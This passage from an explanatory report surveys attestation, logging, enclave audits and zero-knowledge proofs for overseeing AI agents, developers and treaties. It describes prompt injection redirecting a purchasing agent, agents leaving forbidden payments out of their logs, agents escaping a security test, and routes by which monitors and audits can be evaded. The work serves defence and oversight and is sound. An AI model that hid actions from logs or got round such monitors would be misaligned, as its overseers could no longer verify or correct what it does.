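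AEGIS starts from a profile of what the job requires, such as which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which programs it may start and how much data it may send. A small program in the operating system's kernel monitors these actions. Every second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile and can slow, suspend or stop the job. Li and colleagues call this "behavioral attestation".

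The purchasing agent's profile might let it contact only the billing website, the model and the bank. If hidden text in an invoice told the agent to send the customer list to a stranger, the connection itself would violate the profile, so AEGIS wouldn't need to interpret the text.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on a real server, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. Detection took about half a second because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. By then, a typical attack had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough for a password. Half a second is also long enough to send a payment order, so the harness has to check the rule before it makes a payment, and AEGIS can serve only as a backup.

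In a simulation that replayed the same kinds of attack, AEGIS detected all four, while the best older method detected two. Without its optional list of known attack phrases, AEGIS detected three. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the profiles, so an attacker who studied a profile might do better. AEGIS also raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions. If those actions were independent, this is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

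AEGIS has two limits that matter to the bank:

- Any action that the profile permits counts as acceptable. The payment to the criminal's account would pass, because the agent is supposed to send payment orders to the bank.
- The kernel, the monitoring program and the job scheduler have to be honest, and all of them belong to the operator. AEGIS helps a company catch an agent that someone has hijacked, but gives the bank no protection against the company. For that, the kernel would have to run in an enclave whose measurements the bank could check.

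### What a log leaves out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OPAQUE cites the attack as a reason to adopt TRACE, but the attested software's log does not record actions that bypass the software.

Many logs use a chain of hashes to reveal later changes. As in an enclave's measurement register, each hash depends on the one before, so changing an entry changes every later hash. A company that holds the signing key could still delete an entry, recompute the rest of the chain and sign it again. The auditor can detect this by collecting the latest hash every evening and checking that the next day's chain continues from it.

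A signed hash chain protects only what the software wrote down. If the agent never recorded a payment, the chain is still intact and every signature is still valid. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who omitted or invented entries in a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all of them.

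Zhao also proves that no method of analyzing the agent's log alone can reveal whether the agent left out a forbidden action. Suppose the log contains two permitted payments. The agent may have made only those two, or it may also have made a forbidden payment and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether the agent followed the rules.

Refuting a claim about an agent is therefore easier than supporting it. One forbidden payment is enough to show that the agent broke its limit, but to show that it never did, the auditor needs a record in which any forbidden payment would have appeared.

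#### Closing the other routes

A log can support the claim that nothing else happened if every route to the outside passes through the logger. An enclave can help, because the auditor can read the approved software and check that:

- the agent has no network connection except through the logger
- only the logger holds the passwords and keys for the bank, the email account and other services
- the agent can't switch the logger off or change its entries
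- the logger sends each entry to an outside party before it carries out the action, so that the operator can't lose the last entries by switching off the machine

Ordinary recording tools often meet none of these conditions. Khare, who wrote a recording program called AgentTrace, explains that each recording method captures a different part of an agent's session. For example, a program placed between the agent and its tools records only the requests that pass through it.

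Even a perfect logger covers only its own enclave. If the company's staff also know the bank password, they can pay an invoice by hand, and the agent's log will correctly omit the payment. The bank could give the agent a signing key that exists only inside the enclave, and attribute any payment order signed with a different key to someone else.

#### Records from the other side

The auditor can also look for a second record that the agent doesn't write. In Zhao's example, every email leaves the firm through a gateway. The agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway counted four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the missing email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell unless the gateway also records which program sent each email.

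Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which every online service the agent uses would keep such a record:

1. The agent calls a service and presents a token that authorises the call. The token contains the public key of the agent's owner.
2. The service signs a receipt with the time, the type of action and hashes of the request and response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log.
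4. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token and checks them.

The token's issuer has signed it, so whoever runs the agent can't replace the owner's key. They also can't forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's signing key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a weaker kind of receipt, which the agent's own harness signs with a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so the receipts can reveal when it falsely claims to have looked up an invoice. But the operator does have access and could forge receipts. Any outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one, because checking a signature requires the same key.

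Sello adds little computation. On a laptop, Figuera measured 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt is 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log on the same computer, so they leave out the time to send receipts over the internet.

The harder problems are outside the cryptography. A service could collude with the operator and sign false receipts. The keeper of the log could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that owners who need the full set query several independent logs or download a whole log and search it themselves. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. Figuera writes that no services had adopted the protocol by 2026 and that they have little reason to, so for now the owner can't infer anything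 from a missing receipt.

For payments, the bank statement already provides a second record that an auditor can compare with the agent's log. A payment missing from the log bypassed the logger, while a log entry with no matching payment means the order failed or never existed. There is usually no such second record of the files an agent has read.

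## Can attestation support oversight of developers and agreements between states?

A bank only needs to know how one purchasing agent handled its invoices, but a regulator may want to know whether a developer watches for customers trying to build weapons, what data it trained a model on, or whether it did a larger training run than it reported. The evidence is in the developer's private records and on its computers, sometimes in a rival country.

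### An auditor in a box

An "auditor in a box" is a language model that reads private records inside an enclave and releases only the kinds of findings both sides agreed on beforehand. Its designers published the idea with a prototype in 2026.

The two sides first write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Each step is either ordinary code or a prompt for a named open model. Both sides sign the plan, check the enclave's report, and encrypt their data so that only the enclave can read it. A language model is useful because many audit questions, such as whether a conversation seeks help with a pathogen, are hard to answer with ordinary code. The model is open so that both sides can test how it responds to the prompts.

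#### Monitoring with a fixed scope

Some customers insist that an AI company delete their conversations immediately. The company can then check each message only as it arrives, and may miss a series of questions that look harmless one by one but together describe a weapon. If it keeps the conversations, customers have to trust that it searches them only for weapons, because the same software could search for political opinions with a different prompt.

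The proposed compromise keeps the conversations encrypted, with the only decryption key inside the enclave. The customer and the company sign a plan that fixes the permitted questions, and the enclave refuses to run any question from the company that falls outside it. A short program limits each answer, for example to a single yes or no.

That limit holds even if a malicious message takes control of the model, because each run can release at most one bit. The plan also has to limit the number of runs. A company that could ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions might learn 1,000 bits, enough to spell out about 125 characters of a private message.

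The guarantee covers only the encrypted copy. Unless the company's commercial model also runs in an enclave, the company's servers handle every conversation in readable form while the model answers. The company could secretly save a second copy then and search it for anything, and the enclave's report would still be true.

#### Recurring outside audits

In the other use, an outside evaluator first spends some time at the developer, with access to its data and part of its code, and decides which questions matter, such as whether the developer trains its models on their own written reasoning. The evaluator then writes a plan for answering the question automatically. After the visit, the enclave might release a one-bit answer each week.

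In both uses, the developer's systems supply the records, and the enclave can't detect missing ones, just as the reader of an agent's log can't. The designers rely on the evaluator's wider access for evidence that no activity is missing from the records. The evaluator has to return regularly to confirm that the plan still receives current records and to look for new questions. Between visits, the developer could start a second training system whose records never reach the enclave.

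#### When the model makes a mistake

A developer that the model has wrongly flagged can appeal inside the enclave. It can correct the record, for instance by fixing a misleading spelling mistake, and rerun the model. Or it can propose a second question, whose answer might show that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. A public ledger lists rejected and accepted appeals, so repeated attempts would look suspicious. The designers argue that an innocent party will always have evidence that clears it, so they could make the model oversensitive on purpose.

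A guilty developer can get around the ledger by testing edits on its own copy of the open model, as it can with a public guardrail, until one removes the flag. The ledger would then show a single successful appeal, as it would for an honest correction. To counter a similar problem with hidden instructions in the records, the designers suggest that the enclave choose at random between several models and that each side add a filter the other can't examine. Both measures would also make tested edits less reliable.

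Appeals don't help with violations that the model misses, because the party that benefits has no reason to report them. The model may also lack the knowledge to answer, for example if it has to work out how a developer's scheduling software divides jobs among its GPUs.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. But the public demonstration lets anyone sign in as either side and see both sides' data, and nobody with a reason to cheat has tested the system.

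### The case for and against monitoring through enclaves

Gloria Z considered whether governments could monitor AI services through the enclaves that some companies already use to keep customers' chats private. She wrote the analysis in June 2026 for a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

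Her main argument in favour is that oversight does not require anyone to read the chats. An auditor could examine the approved software and confirm that it sends every request through a safety filter, checks the user's permissions, and logs how much computation it uses. The enclave's report would then show that a server runs that software. A customer's phone makes nearly the same check when it connects to a private AI service, so governments could build on systems that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already have commercial reasons to maintain.

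The commercial systems, however, are designed to stop a dishonest operator from cutting corners. A treaty has to deal with a stronger opponent, a government that controls the building and may have influence over the chip maker. A company gains little from protecting its product against such an opponent. Gloria Z also expects ordinary neglect, such as late updates and verifiers that don't check for revoked keys, to give a cheat the easiest opportunities.

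The largest gap is that each report describes one virtual machine. An operator can start a second one on the same server, with a different model and no filter, and neither machine can see the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of this capacity, the hidden part performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

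A treaty proposed by MIRI sets a strict training threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Hidden capacity of 10¹⁷ operations per second would reach that threshold in about 116 days, but would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the figure in several American state laws. A small amount of undetected computing is therefore a serious problem for a strict treaty but a minor one for those laws.

Gloria Z lists several ways to look for hidden work:

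- An auditor can compare the declared jobs with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic.
- An auditor can ask a GPU for a quick calculation with weights that should be in its memory. If the weights are elsewhere, the answer will come too late.
- An auditor can pick declared jobs at random and run them again.
- Counters in the chip can record how many operations it performs, though researchers have shown that such counters can also reveal secrets from inside an enclave.

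None of these yet gives a reliable upper limit on hidden computation. Gloria Z considers this one of the hardest problems, but she still favours investment in enclaves and in chips with open designs. Her optimism seems more justified for a national regulator, which can search a building and fine a company, than for a treaty between rivals.

### What can a developer prove about training?

Claims about training mostly concern the data, amount of computation, or procedure the developer used. For example, a developer might claim that its procedure for a training run included no reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

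Proving such claims with mathematics is harder than proving an answer, because training repeats three operations millions of times. The model processes a batch of data, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and a program called the optimiser adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* compares several systems that prove something about training:

| System | What it proves | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
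|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | That training met a privacy guarantee | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | OPT-1.3B, a language model | 1.3 billion | 59 s |

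At the speed Kaizen achieved on VGG-11, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years to prove, and VGG-11 is tiny compared with a current language model.

#### Judging training by its result

zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, is much faster because it leaves out the training. It works like this:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values.
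2. The developer commits to the finished model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test text, which the developer could not have prepared the model for.
4. The developer proves what value the committed model achieves on that text.

The loss is the average surprisal of the correct next token in a text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The paper cites a case in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 27% to 37%. A developer that claims to have trained its model further on medical papers could prove such an improvement.

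The system attests a test result, although the paper's title calls it a "proof of training". The proof would be equally valid if the developer had trained the model on stolen medical records, used ten times the declared computation, or copied another company's model. A very low loss on a particular document suggests that it was in the training data, but an ordinary loss is weak evidence that it was not.

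For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds, after a one-time commitment that takes two to three and a half minutes. A 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds. Checking the proof takes less than half a second in each case. The researchers measured the separate operations on made-up numbers, estimated some of the times from fitted curves, and added the results, rather than timing a complete proof of a real model.

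#### Checking the training run itself

A proposal from June 2026 would check the run directly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a developer could do this for the largest models while spending only a few percent more on training. Their design combines published hashes with a witness that the developer doesn't control:

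1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data set and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash selected intermediate values, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. A device on the network cables between the servers hashes the data that pass through. Without it, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.
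4. The auditor picks steps and values at random. The developer runs those steps again from saved weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match both sets of hashes.

The proof covers the floating-point calculation that the GPUs performed, so it avoids the mismatch between a model and its whole-number version. This requires the GPUs to produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a step.

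The same records can support all three kinds of claim. For computation, each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and checks that the total is still below a declared limit. The procedure is fixed by the published hash, which hides the model's architecture from the auditor. For data, the auditor picks documents at random, and the developer proves how a public classifier labels them without revealing the text. If the auditor samples n documents, the chance that the sample understates the true share of forbidden documents by more than ε is at most

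e^(−2nε²).

The auditor needs about 23,000 documents to keep this chance below 1% with a margin of one percentage point. Forbidden material that the classifier doesn't recognise would still go unnoticed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra training cost for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a budget of $100 million. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would add 1.6 to 8.2% and hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5%, for a total of about 2 to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps would also take 81 terabytes. An earlier estimate of the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training was around 500,000 times. Most of the difference comes from proving only random samples and running the heavy calculations on GPUs outside the proof.

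The repeatability estimate comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, so it may not hold for a model almost 60 times larger. Large runs often split each layer across several GPUs, and the existing repeatable method for combining their results reduces communication speed by 64 to 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

Random checks can miss rare violations, as they can for model outputs. Checking 4,605 randomly chosen values is almost certain to reveal an error that affects at least 1% of all values. But if a developer secretly used forbidden data in 100 steps out of a million, an auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have only about a 10% chance of picking one of them.

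Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems, including how to match network traffic to the values inside the model. They think the riskiest is proving the backward pass for a network with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They probably mean proving the floating-point calculation, because Kaizen had already proved training steps for a larger network.

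The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and traffic between GPUs in the same server, so it doesn't cover much of how companies now build their strongest models. The researchers hope for a deployable proof of concept within about three years and expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

### A treaty between rivals

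Imagine that countries A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and that companies in A make the chips used in both. Enclave reports would be doubtful evidence for either side, because B would have to trust chip makers under A's government, and A would have to trust machines that B's engineers could attack physically. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country. Projects such as OpenTitan publish chip designs that both sides could study, but a published design doesn't show what a factory built.

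Zero-knowledge proofs reduce dependence on chip makers, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still need a witness on the network. An attested network card could serve as this witness in existing data centres, though both countries would have to trust its maker. Against a well-resourced state, the researchers want a separate device that the auditor owns and installs.

B's inspectors would then need access to A's data centres to install the devices and check that no cable bypasses them. A would have reason to worry that a device that reads network traffic could also be used to steal a model. The two countries could examine each device together and allow it to output only hashes, but they would have to agree on these arrangements for every site.

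#### Finding undeclared computers

Attestation covers only machines that take part, so a hidden data centre sends no report and triggers no failed check. Gloria Z compares AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear agreements, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make them. The comparison has limits, since chips don't give off radiation and anyone can copy a finished model across a border.

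For example, if sales records show that A bought 100,000 chips and its declared sites produce valid reports from only 97,000 different chips, inspectors know to ask about the other 3,000. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the missing chips could reach the treaty's limit in about four days at full speed. Attestation makes the count more reliable because each chip has its own key, so A can't count one chip twice. But attestation can't locate the missing chips, and if A copied a chip's key, it could move that chip elsewhere and still make it appear to be at a declared site. Finding hidden sites would still require sales records, electricity data, intelligence and inspections.

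Earlier treaties also combined several methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, visit sites and have taken environmental samples since 1997. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declare their facilities and accept routine inspections, but none has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspected site. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. Attestation could do some of the routine checking at declared AI sites, leaving inspectors more time to search for undeclared ones.

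Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools have to exist before negotiations begin. IFP, an American policy institute, similarly recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

### What current laws and pledges require

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Auditors check whether developers have complied with the law, which requires them to follow their own published safety frameworks. A violation can cost up to $1 million the first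 time and $3 million after that.

The law gives auditors access to records but doesn't require the records to be attested. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows developers to restrict copying and note-taking and to require that auditors read the materials on company premises. Its audit provision doesn't mention enclaves, hashes or cryptographic proofs. The closest provision is a separate rule that developers publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims".

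Attestation could still be useful under these rules. An auditor who is not allowed to copy a million internal records could agree with the developer on how an enclave will search them. The Illinois text also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so attested evidence could become normal if the profession adopted it. A proof of the computation used in training would help settle whether the law applies, since that depends on the 10²⁶ threshold. For now, enforcement of such thresholds relies on what developers report about themselves, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note.

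California's new laws are mainly about the auditors, and the descriptions cited here mention no requirement for technical attestation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under the June version of AB 1405, as summarised on CalMatters, a state agency could investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

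The main voluntary commitment also relies on people. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Neither commitment, as reported, requires signed or cryptographic evidence. But embedded evaluators could learn which records exist and which computers produce them, something an auditor in a box can't find out by itself.
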